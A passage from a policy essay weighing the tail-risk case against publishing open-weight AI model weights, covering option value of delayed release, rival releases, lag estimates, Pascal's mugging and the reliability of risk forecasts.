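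The evidence in biology is thinner. Models helped novices a lot on computer tasks but gave them no clear gain in the laboratory. Those trials measured only the skills an attacker would need, and none had a second group using the same models to detect an outbreak or develop a treatment. Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle who benefits. Such tests can show what a model would contribute to an attack, but the speed of defence also depends on factories, regulators and public health services, which a developer can't test by questioning a model. The pandemic provides good support for his claim that defence is slow, but his claim that attacks would be fast is a forecast, which he presented as a worry.

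### The missing premise

The swap from the original charge shows how much generality can do for the tail-risk argument. Written out, the reply would be:

1. Model M can help with every step of an attack in any field, combine scattered findings and do some of the work itself.
2. Nobody should make such a thing available to everyone.
3. Therefore nobody should publish the weights of M.

Textbooks lack AI's generality, so they do not fit premise 1, and the argument no longer applies to libraries. But computers are general too. They fit premise 1, and premise 2 would then forbid selling them to the public.

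Supporters can repair the argument by replacing premise 2 with the claim that publishing M would give attackers more help than closed models and earlier releases already do, that defenders could not fully offset this extra help, and that the benefits would not make up for the remaining harm. This could be true of a model without being true of a computer. It could also be true of a model's biological skills but not its software skills, so a single decision about releasing the weights would have to account for both.

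AISI's tests so far cannot establish this premise even for cyber, because they measured attacks on networks without anyone responding. In April the institute planned to add simulated networks with real-time incident response. A test on such a network, with defenders using the same model as the attacker, would come much closer to establishing the premise.

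## Why a released model cannot be recalled, and what follows

If a developer publishes a model's weights and a later test of attackers against defenders shows that the model favours attackers, nobody can collect the copies. Supporters of restriction often base their case on this. The owner of a search engine, by contrast, can remove a page from the results or shut the service down.

### Irreversible acts and irreversible harms

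"Irreversible" can describe an act or a harm. Publishing weights is an irreversible act because nobody can undo it, and the deaths of millions of people would be an irreversible harm because nobody could repair it. Either can occur without the other. A shop that sells a dangerous chemical can stop tomorrow, but it can't bring back anyone the chemical has killed. A newspaper can't recall this morning's edition, but a misprinted football score in it does no lasting damage.

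Neither the permanence of a release nor that of death answers the charge. A publisher can't recall a textbook that thousands of people have bought, and scientists can't unpublish the smallpox genome, so a rule against irreversible acts would prohibit libraries. A rule against anything that might contribute to deaths would prohibit cars and kitchen knives. Combining the two rules doesn't help much, because a microbiology textbook also can't be recalled and might contribute to a catastrophe.

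The risk that a release adds may also fade, though the copies remain. An attacker gains little from an old model once a better one is free. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less. But free models improve that fast partly because developers keep releasing them. Each release could add risk only briefly while the total risk from all of them grows.

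Because a released model can't be recalled, its developer may do better to delay release until more is known.

### The value of waiting

Two economic papers from 1974 made this idea precise. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth preserved. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that if better information is coming, a planner who only compares the average benefits expected today will develop too readily. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about averages should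 give something up to keep the choice open.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 300 in the second period. Publishing now is worth

2 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 5

The expected harm of 15 is less than the benefit of 20, so the inequality Δp × L > B does not rule out the release. Now suppose the developer can hold the weights for one period and learn by the end of it whether the model is dangerous. It gives up the first period's benefit and then publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth

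0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as releasing now. By waiting, the developer loses 10.5 in benefits but avoids an expected loss of 15. A release can therefore pass the expected-harm test and still be premature.

If the probability of danger is p, publishing now is worth 20 − 300p and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 10/290, or about 3.4%, and waiting is better above that. Irreversibility changes the decision when p is between 3.4% and about 6.7%, because publishing at once is then better than never publishing but worse than waiting.

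The same calculation gives a sensible answer for books. If a textbook had the same benefits and the same possible loss but only a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, publishing now would be worth almost 20 and waiting almost 10. So the option-value argument doesn't count against publishing books, but only because someone has estimated the chance of harm. The result also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 3 million instead of 300, waiting would be better whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 1 in 300,000.

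### What a period of closed service can teach

Waiting has this advantage only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing in the first period, it still faces a 5% chance of danger. Publishing then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so its best remaining choice is never to publish, which is worth 0, less than the 5 from publishing at the start. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to explain what people will learn by the end of it.

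Real tests fall between learning everything and learning nothing. Suppose a test never condemns a safe model but catches a dangerous one with probability d. Waiting is then worth

9.5 − 14.5 × (1 − d)

which exceeds 5 only if d is above about 69%. A test that catches half of the dangerous models would not justify the delay in this example.

In the meantime, the developer can sell access without releasing the weights, which brings some of the benefit and shows how people use the model. If closed service is worth 6 a period, and the developer publishes after one period unless the model proves dangerous, the total rises to 6 + 9.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 15.8. This assumes that the closed model causes no catastrophe, which is optimistic given how often people get round safeguards.

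Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, giving access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, yet it wrote in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. The weights have been public since 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported.

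Two weeks gave outsiders little time to assess the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of the model's cyber skills on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model could build complete software attacks on its own and noted that defenders could use the same skills. Z.ai could have acted on such findings if it had waited for them, but by the time they appeared it could no longer recall the weights.

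A longer closed period would give outside testers time to finish. The developer could also see what customers ask for, including attempts at misuse, and withdraw the model if something went wrong. But customers of a closed service usually can't retrain the model freely, so their behaviour reveals little about what others could turn it into by retraining it.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. By Z.ai's own figures, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can develop attacks on real software flaws. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so other groups already had much of the same starting material, though few had Z.ai's skills and computing power. A test of GLM-5.2 as published would not have measured what that further training could add. Developers can get a better estimate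 by fine-tuning a model for harmful tasks themselves before publishing it, as Seger and colleagues recommended.

The length of a useful wait depends on the danger. Skilled testers can measure cyber skills within weeks, because the work happens on computers. The laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, but its results appeared about six months after it ended, so a few months of closed service can't supply that kind of evidence.

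### When a rival publishes anyway

The example has so far assumed that the danger stays contained while the developer waits. Suppose instead that a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. If the model is dangerous, the loss now comes whatever the first developer does. Publishing at once is still worth 5, but waiting is worth

9.5 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5

The developer has given up the early benefit without preventing any harm. The figure somewhat understates the value of waiting, because it counts the harm from the rival's release but not the benefit to the rival's users. If the two models are equivalent, the rival's release also supplies most of the benefit, so the first developer's decision makes little difference to either harm or benefit. This applies the marginal-risk framework to future releases, since the second release adds little to a baseline that already includes the first.

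A developer usually doesn't know whether a rival will publish. If the chance is q, waiting is worth 9.5 − 15q, which beats publishing now if q is below 30%. Selling closed access in the meantime reduces the loss from waiting, so waiting is then better for q up to 72%.

The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of q for a company with one of the strongest closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day until 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as caught up if it wins in as few as 5% of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

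The real gap may be wider still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance and make the gap look too large.

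Estimates for cyber skills are similar. In July AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, with about four months on short, separate tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June, matched a closed model from February on cyber and one from December overall. In October Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI warned against extending its result to other skills, so these figures don't show how soon a rival would match a model's abilities in biology.

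A company with a leading closed model can therefore expect several months before anyone publishes an equivalent. A developer that already publishes weights has much less time, because its competitors are closer. DeepSeek published V3.2 on 1 December 2025, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, and Z.ai published GLM-5 on 11 February. The three scored within two points of one another on Epoch AI's index, while the average gap to the closed frontier was eight points. If one of these companies had not released its model, an open-weight model of similar strength would still have appeared within about two months.

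Each company can use this as an excuse, but it is a poor one for all of them together. Suppose two developers face the choice in the example, and both care only about the total result. If both wait, the result is 9.5. If either publishes at once, the result is 5 at best, and the other gains nothing by holding back. Each should wait if it trusts the other to wait, and publish otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. An agreement would be enough to make waiting sensible if each developer could check that the other was keeping it. Commercial rivalry makes cooperation harder, because a company that publishes first may gain customers even when the total result is worse.

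Waiting can also help when a rival is certain to publish, if defenders use the time. In the example, an idle wait is worthwhile only if defenders cut the loss from 300 to below 90. If the developer sells closed access meanwhile, cutting it to below 216 is enough.

The best evidence that defenders use the time comes from Anthropic. It first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic presents the two models as comparable. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag suggests a larger difference. If we count back from GLM-5.3's publication in August, the model matched the closed frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. In that case, the defenders may have had more time left than Anthropic thought.

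After defenders find a flaw, they still have to fix it and get the fix to users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argued that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Anthropic has counted the flaws that defenders found, but it would be more useful to know how many of those flaws had been fixed on users' machines when GLM-5.3 came out.

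### What withholding can make permanent

Critics of restriction point out that waiting has irreversible effects too. AI Frontiers argues that companies have begun to publish weights only for models that trail their best ones. OpenAI agreed to release its open-weight model GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Meta, which has long championed open release, suggested it might keep its most capable future models behind paywalls. AI Frontiers warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of companies.

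A single delay is easy to reverse, because the developer can publish the weights next month. But if every developer holds back every model for six months, users of open-weight models will always be six months behind. If waiting also causes a lasting loss C, such as customers becoming unable to leave one supplier, then waiting is worth 9.5 − C. It beats publishing now only if C is below 4.5, which is less than half of one period's benefit.

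It is hard to say how large C is in practice. For years, open-weight models have been some months behind closed ones, and people have still built a great deal on them. AI Frontiers itself counts more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. But those figures come from a period when several companies chose to publish their models, and a gap enforced by governments could last longer and grow wider.

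A delay can also leave defenders without a tool when they need it. After July's break-in, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Axios. Z.ai had published the model's weights only the month before. If Z.ai had held them back for two months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open-weight model, which might or might not have been good enough.

The larger worry, raised by Howard, is that sole access to very capable AI could give a few companies or governments lasting power. A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, shares this concern, although it mainly warns about open-weight models. Its author calls open models one of the few checks on concentrated power, doesn't support regulating them today, and wants people to look for alternatives while there is still time.

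The essay describes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo expected that by the time an open-weight model could seriously help a terrorist, far stronger closed systems would probably detect the plot. If he is right, even a lag of about a year behind closed models would make open releases much less dangerous. The essay's author replies that closed models are not far enough ahead, and that such protection would require surveillance of AI users worldwide, which no country could impose alone.

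Kokotajlo's reply relies on closed systems being ahead, which is the advantage Howard feared. A larger lead makes closed systems better at containing the misuse of open-weight models, but it also gives their owners more power over everyone else. Withholding weights preserves the choice to publish later, but it could remove the chance to prevent a lasting concentration of power. Anyone who relies on option value has to count both effects, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely either outcome is.

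## Whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging

Both sides of that comparison involve enormous losses whose probabilities nobody has measured. Critics sometimes call such reasoning a Pascal's mugging, in which the stakes of a promise or threat are so large that they decide the choice despite its tiny probability. If the tail-risk argument is a Pascal's mugging, it fails even if AI differs from textbooks in every way the argument's supporters claim, because the same reasoning could justify almost any demand.

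### The mugger's arithmetic

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, since the possible reward is infinite and what a believer gives up is finite. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so belief and disbelief both offer a chance of infinite reward, and these chances cancel.

*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a version with finite stakes, which this reply does not fully answer. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number is far larger.

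Yudkowsky assumed a standard formal rule for initial probabilities, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Describing 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols, so the stranger can raise the number of threatened deaths almost without limit while the probability falls only a little. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation.

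The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. A mugger claims magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Handing over the wallet is then worth

p × V − 1

where p is that chance and V is the number of happy days on offer. At 10 quadrillion days the deal breaks even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which makes it worth 99 days, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

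Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists a more ordinary offer. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the 10 livres in the wallet, but a much lower chance that he would return 20,000 livres. Refusing is right if that chance is below 1 in 2,000. Baumann (2009) noticed in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. It protects Pascal as long as his trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so a promise 100 times as large must be no more than a hundredth as credible. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't guarantee that trust falls this fast.

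A Pascal's mugging combines a minute probability with stakes that the mugger can raise without offering new evidence, and the opposite outcome is about as likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that refusing to pay seemed no more likely to kill people than to save them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes as large as Yudkowsky's, even a slight tendency to do so would be enough to favor paying.

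### What it costs to refuse

Most people want a theory of choice under which Pascal should keep his wallet. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every such theory has an unattractive feature. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

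There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, every swap is an improvement, so an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain good. On a timid theory, the swaps stop being improvements at some point, where no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

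The trilemma also applies to losses, which matter more here. On a theory that is reckless about losses, a certain loss of any size is better than a minute chance of a sufficiently larger one. Developers should then give up all the benefits of open-weight models to avoid a 1 in 10²¹ chance of catastrophe, if the catastrophe were big enough. On a timid theory, it might be wrong to exchange a 10% chance of a billion deaths for a 10.1% chance of a thousand. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments against timidity are especially strong for losses, since additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

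They also show that timidity leads to trouble with ordinary rescues. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. A second plan is just as likely to work, but when it does, it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people otherwise, which is clearly better. A third saves 100,000 people 99 times in 100 and 998 otherwise, which is better again. After 1,000 such steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that prefers the original plan to this one has to reject at least one of the steps, although each step saves ten times as many people in 99 of every 100 cases where the plan works and only one fewer person in the other.

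*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for taking the gamble. Wilkinson compares spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one malaria death with spending it on research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He argues that the research is better, however small the chance, and that denying this has worse implications. People who deny it must sometimes let their judgements depend on events that nobody can affect, such as how life went in ancient Egypt. They may also have to rank two options in a way they already know they would reverse if they learned more.

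Wilkinson grants that his conclusion is counterintuitive, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people consider an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings may not persuade anyone to pay the mugger, but they count against dismissing a risk of 1% or 0.1% just because it feels negligible.

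The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a universal decision theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, he compares formal decision theory to a tool that breaks when values are huge, and thinks people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. On that view, someone could use expected harm to judge an ordinary release and refuse to apply it to the mugger.

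Whether the tool fails for open release depends on the size of the stakes. About 8 billion people are alive, so a catastrophe that killed all of them, at Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, would mean less than a millionth of one expected death. Any sensible estimate of a release's benefit is larger than that. If L counts only people now living, it has an upper limit, so a low enough probability always defeats the argument.

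Counting future generations removes that ceiling. If humanity could have 10 quadrillion descendants, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of extinction means one expected life lost, and a 1 in 10 trillion chance means 1,000. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, builds a mugging from plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it. A tail-risk argument that relies on unborn generations to make up for a tiny Δp has the same structure. The case against helping bioterrorists usually doesn't rely on future generations.

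### One in a thousand

In his 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year. If every resulting pandemic killed 30 million people, as COVID-19 did, that estimate would imply that the models raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by about 0.33 percentage points, although he wrote only that the increase was somewhat above 0.1%.

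The same total could also come from rarer and worse events. For example, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of 30 million deaths and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 700 million add up to 100,000 expected deaths a year, 70% of them from the rarer event. Greenblatt wrote that the harm is heavy-tailed, since pandemics vary enormously in size and one attack might inspire others. A probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is small, but it is still a trillion times the probability that the mugger keeps his promise.

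Regulators act on smaller probabilities than these. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about 1 in a billion per hour of flight.

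| Case | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Final ticket in Beckstead and Thomas | below 1 in 10²¹ | 10^50,000 happy years |
| Mugger in Bostrom | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1,000 quadrillion happy days |
| Aviation guideline, per failure type | 1 in a billion per flight hour | loss of an airliner |
| US reactor benchmark, large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | serious radiation release |
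| Greenblatt's estimate, if every pandemic were the size of COVID-19 | about 1 in 300 a year | 30 million deaths |

The aviation and reactor figures are for a single hour or a single reactor, so they need to be added up before they can be compared with Greenblatt's estimate. If about 95 American reactors each just met the benchmark, the chance of a large release somewhere in the country would be about 0.1% a year. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year, a failure that just met the aviation guideline would have a 5% chance of destroying one that year. So regulators act on yearly risks of roughly the size Greenblatt estimated, even for accidents that would kill far fewer than 30 million people.

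The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. Supporters of AI safety work often make the same complaint, and they are right about Greenblatt's estimate, because a critic could defeat the argument by showing that the probability is low enough. At 1 in a billion a year, a pandemic that kills 30 million would cause 0.03 expected deaths a year, and almost any benefit would justify the release. In Bostrom's story, Pascal can't win by lowering the probability he gives to the mugger keeping his promise, because the mugger raises the offer.

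The estimate compares a world where such models are freely available with one where nobody has released any and closed models have good safeguards. A single company's release may add much less. But a small individual share does not make a decision Pascalian. The same reference entry compares this to voting, since one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, yet few people regard voting as a Pascal's mugging.

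One commenter on Greenblatt's essay pointed out that the security expert Bruce Schneier had run a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply. Readers supplied plenty, yet real terrorists have rarely done anything like that. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but he doubted that anyone could confidently rule out a handful of slightly competent attempts. He believed his estimate was close to those of experts in the field. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low and asked how he had arrived at it.

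### Probabilities that nobody can check

A better objection than the one about small numbers is that the figure of 1 in 1,000 may be a guess that looks like a measurement. A nuclear engineer can count how often pumps and valves fail and work out how often several would fail together. Nobody can do that for bioterrorists with a new kind of assistant.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this case against estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and find only three ways:

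- Inductive estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases.
- Deductive estimates come from a reliable model of how something works. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No such model exists for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and human decisions.
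- Subjective estimates come from a forecaster's judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting other events, was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated tail risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates the probability of every rarer event, sometimes enormously, yet under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens,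 so an uncertain forecaster does better to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters.

These objections concern extinction caused by AI, whereas misuse of an open-weight model is a more familiar kind of event. There have been small biological attacks, and natural pandemics show how many people a new disease can kill. But, as with web search, the lack of a past disaster is weak evidence of safety, because fifty years without a pandemic started by terrorists would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or one in a million. The formula Δp ≈ n × m × (k₁ − k₀) is a rough model of the added risk. Trials with novices have measured part of it, but the number of attackers and their chance of overcoming the other obstacles are still matters of judgement. Estimates for misuse therefore have more support than estimates for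 extinction, and much less than those for asteroids or cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on open release as an example of a policy that needs better support. They argue that the cost falls mainly on people who would have benefited from open models, and that governments should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. Their objection is to laws, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so it does not apply to a developer that withholds its own weights because of an uncertain estimate. A developer that publishes its weights also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to take, so the appeal to freedom gives some support to restrictions too.

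### How uncertainty cuts

A reader commented below the essay that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high.

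Some precautions would save many lives if the risk is large and lose little if it is negligible. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders, with checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs. He also suggests that developers remove hazardous virology data before training an open-weight model, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. If the true figure is 100,000 deaths a year, a threefold cut would prevent about 67,000 of them. But a ban on publishing capable models would lose a great deal if the risk turned out to be negligible.

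Uncertainty also raises the expected harm, which helps supporters of restriction, perhaps too much. Suppose five equally credible experts put the added yearly chance of a 30-million-death pandemic at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The middle estimate implies 3,000 expected deaths a year, but the calculation uses the average, which is 1 in 450 and implies about 67,000. The most worried expert's estimate accounts for 90% of that figure, and without it the figure falls to about 8,300.

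One high guess can largely determine the average, and nobody can prove the guess wrong. This is where the expected-harm version of the argument comes closest to a Pascal's mugging. The mugger raises V without evidence, and a careless analyst can raise Δp in the same way. Discarding the highest estimate does not solve this, because the most worried expert may be the one who understands the danger. The group has to ask that expert for reasons and give the estimate less weight if the reasons are poor.

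Forecasters reply that refusing to give numbers is worse. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one that is harder to hold someone to later. Numbers can also help people track how opinion shifts as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February.

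That kind of accountability works when the outcome is known within months, but an estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year may never be tested. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer events, such as scores on particular tests. The laboratory trial with novices was one such event, and forecasters greatly overestimated how many participants with access to models would succeed. Their error is a reason to lower any estimate of Δp that assumed large gains from the models of that time, though it doesn't prove that the same people overestimate the risk of pandemics.

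### Replacing the single number

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more than a probability. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief, which measures the strength of positive evidence, is one in six. As many as four sides could have a star, since only two are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is four in six. Judging from the visible sides alone, someone might put the probability at one in three. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance about the hidden sides.

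An expert's opinion then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is

C / (C + N)

so very different opinions can produce the same figure. Suppose one expert is sure of everything relevant and gives 0.001, 0.999 and 0. Another knows little and gives 0.0001, 0.0999 and 0.9. Both put the probability at 1 in 1,000. For the first expert, the Plausibility of a catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000, but for the second it is about 90%. The two would need different things from a government. The second has a good reason to pay for more research, and the first has little left to learn.

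Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He acknowledges that the new numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that there are several ways to combine experts' answers. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, their combined Belief can be 3%, 4% or 32%, depending on how much of the remainder counts as ignorance and which rule the analyst uses.

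Lohn's terms clarify the dispute over open release. The signatories of the open-weights letter want protections tied to demonstrated harms, which amounts to acting on Belief. Supporters of restriction who point out that nobody can rule out a catastrophe are appealing to Plausibility, and Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate stronger policy. But acting on Plausibility alone would be a mistake, because when people know little, almost everything is plausible, including the claim that an open-weight model will help someone stop the next pandemic.

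### Which versions are Pascalian

The possibility version has all the features of a Pascal's mugging. It forbids release if the chance of catastrophe is above zero, and it requires no evidence that the loss would be as large as its supporters fear. It also leaves out the harms that restricting release could cause, such as the concentration of power that Howard feared. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar criticism of the precautionary principle in 1999, when he compared it with Pascal's wager and objected that a precaution might cause a catastrophe too.

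With estimates like Greenblatt's, the expected-harm version is not Pascalian. People act on probabilities of this size every day, history gives a rough scale for the deaths, and his argument also considers that release might lower the chance of AI systems taking control. The estimate may still be badly wrong, but that is an ordinary reason to look for better evidence. The argument becomes Pascalian when a supporter responds to evidence for a lower Δp by raising L, for instance by adding all future generations, or when one unsupported guess produces most of the expected harm.

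The threshold version avoids the problem as long as a test can detect the capability. But when Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices, it was saying that such help was plausible. That was a reasonable basis for adding safeguards to a closed model, since the company could remove them later. A permanent ban on publication needs a stronger basis, because "cannot rule out" will remain true of every capable model unless the developer decides in advance what test result would rule the danger out.

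## Where a principled line could be drawn

A developer can decide in advance which test results would make a model too dangerous to release. Such a rule restricts some releases without also restricting textbooks and search engines. People on both sides of the dispute have proposed rules of this kind, some for legislators and some for companies to apply to themselves.

A principled line must allow textbooks and search engines, or the charge succeeds. It must also rule out releasing a model that reliably guides a novice to a weapon of mass harm. Even AI Frontiers, which wants open release to be the default, accepts that some risks would be unacceptable. Finally, the line must not depend on how the risk is divided. If a rule forbids one large increase in risk but allows ten small ones that add up to the same danger, developers can get around it by making smaller, more frequent releases.

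### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest rule treats very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714 to solve the St Petersburg paradox, in which a game has an infinite expected payout but nobody would pay much to play it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019, proposing to discard every outcome whose probability is below some threshold and calculate expected value from the rest. Under this rule, Pascal's mugger gets nothing, because a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below any sensible threshold.

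Suppose governments ignore any release that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. If each of ten models is enough of an advance to add its own 0.05 points, governments would ignore all ten, even though together they add about 0.5 points, five times the threshold. For a catastrophe that kills 30 million people, that is about 150,000 expected deaths a year.

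A probability floor can fail even for a single choice. In an example from Pruss (2022), *How to discount small probabilities*, a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 1,000 and the floor is 1 in 1,000, each of the 1,002 possible results falls below the floor. The game is worth almost $500 on average, but a player who ignores every result below the floor has no results left to count. Pruss proposes an amendment to save the idea. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep either brings back the extreme gambles the floor was meant to block or leads to circular preferences.

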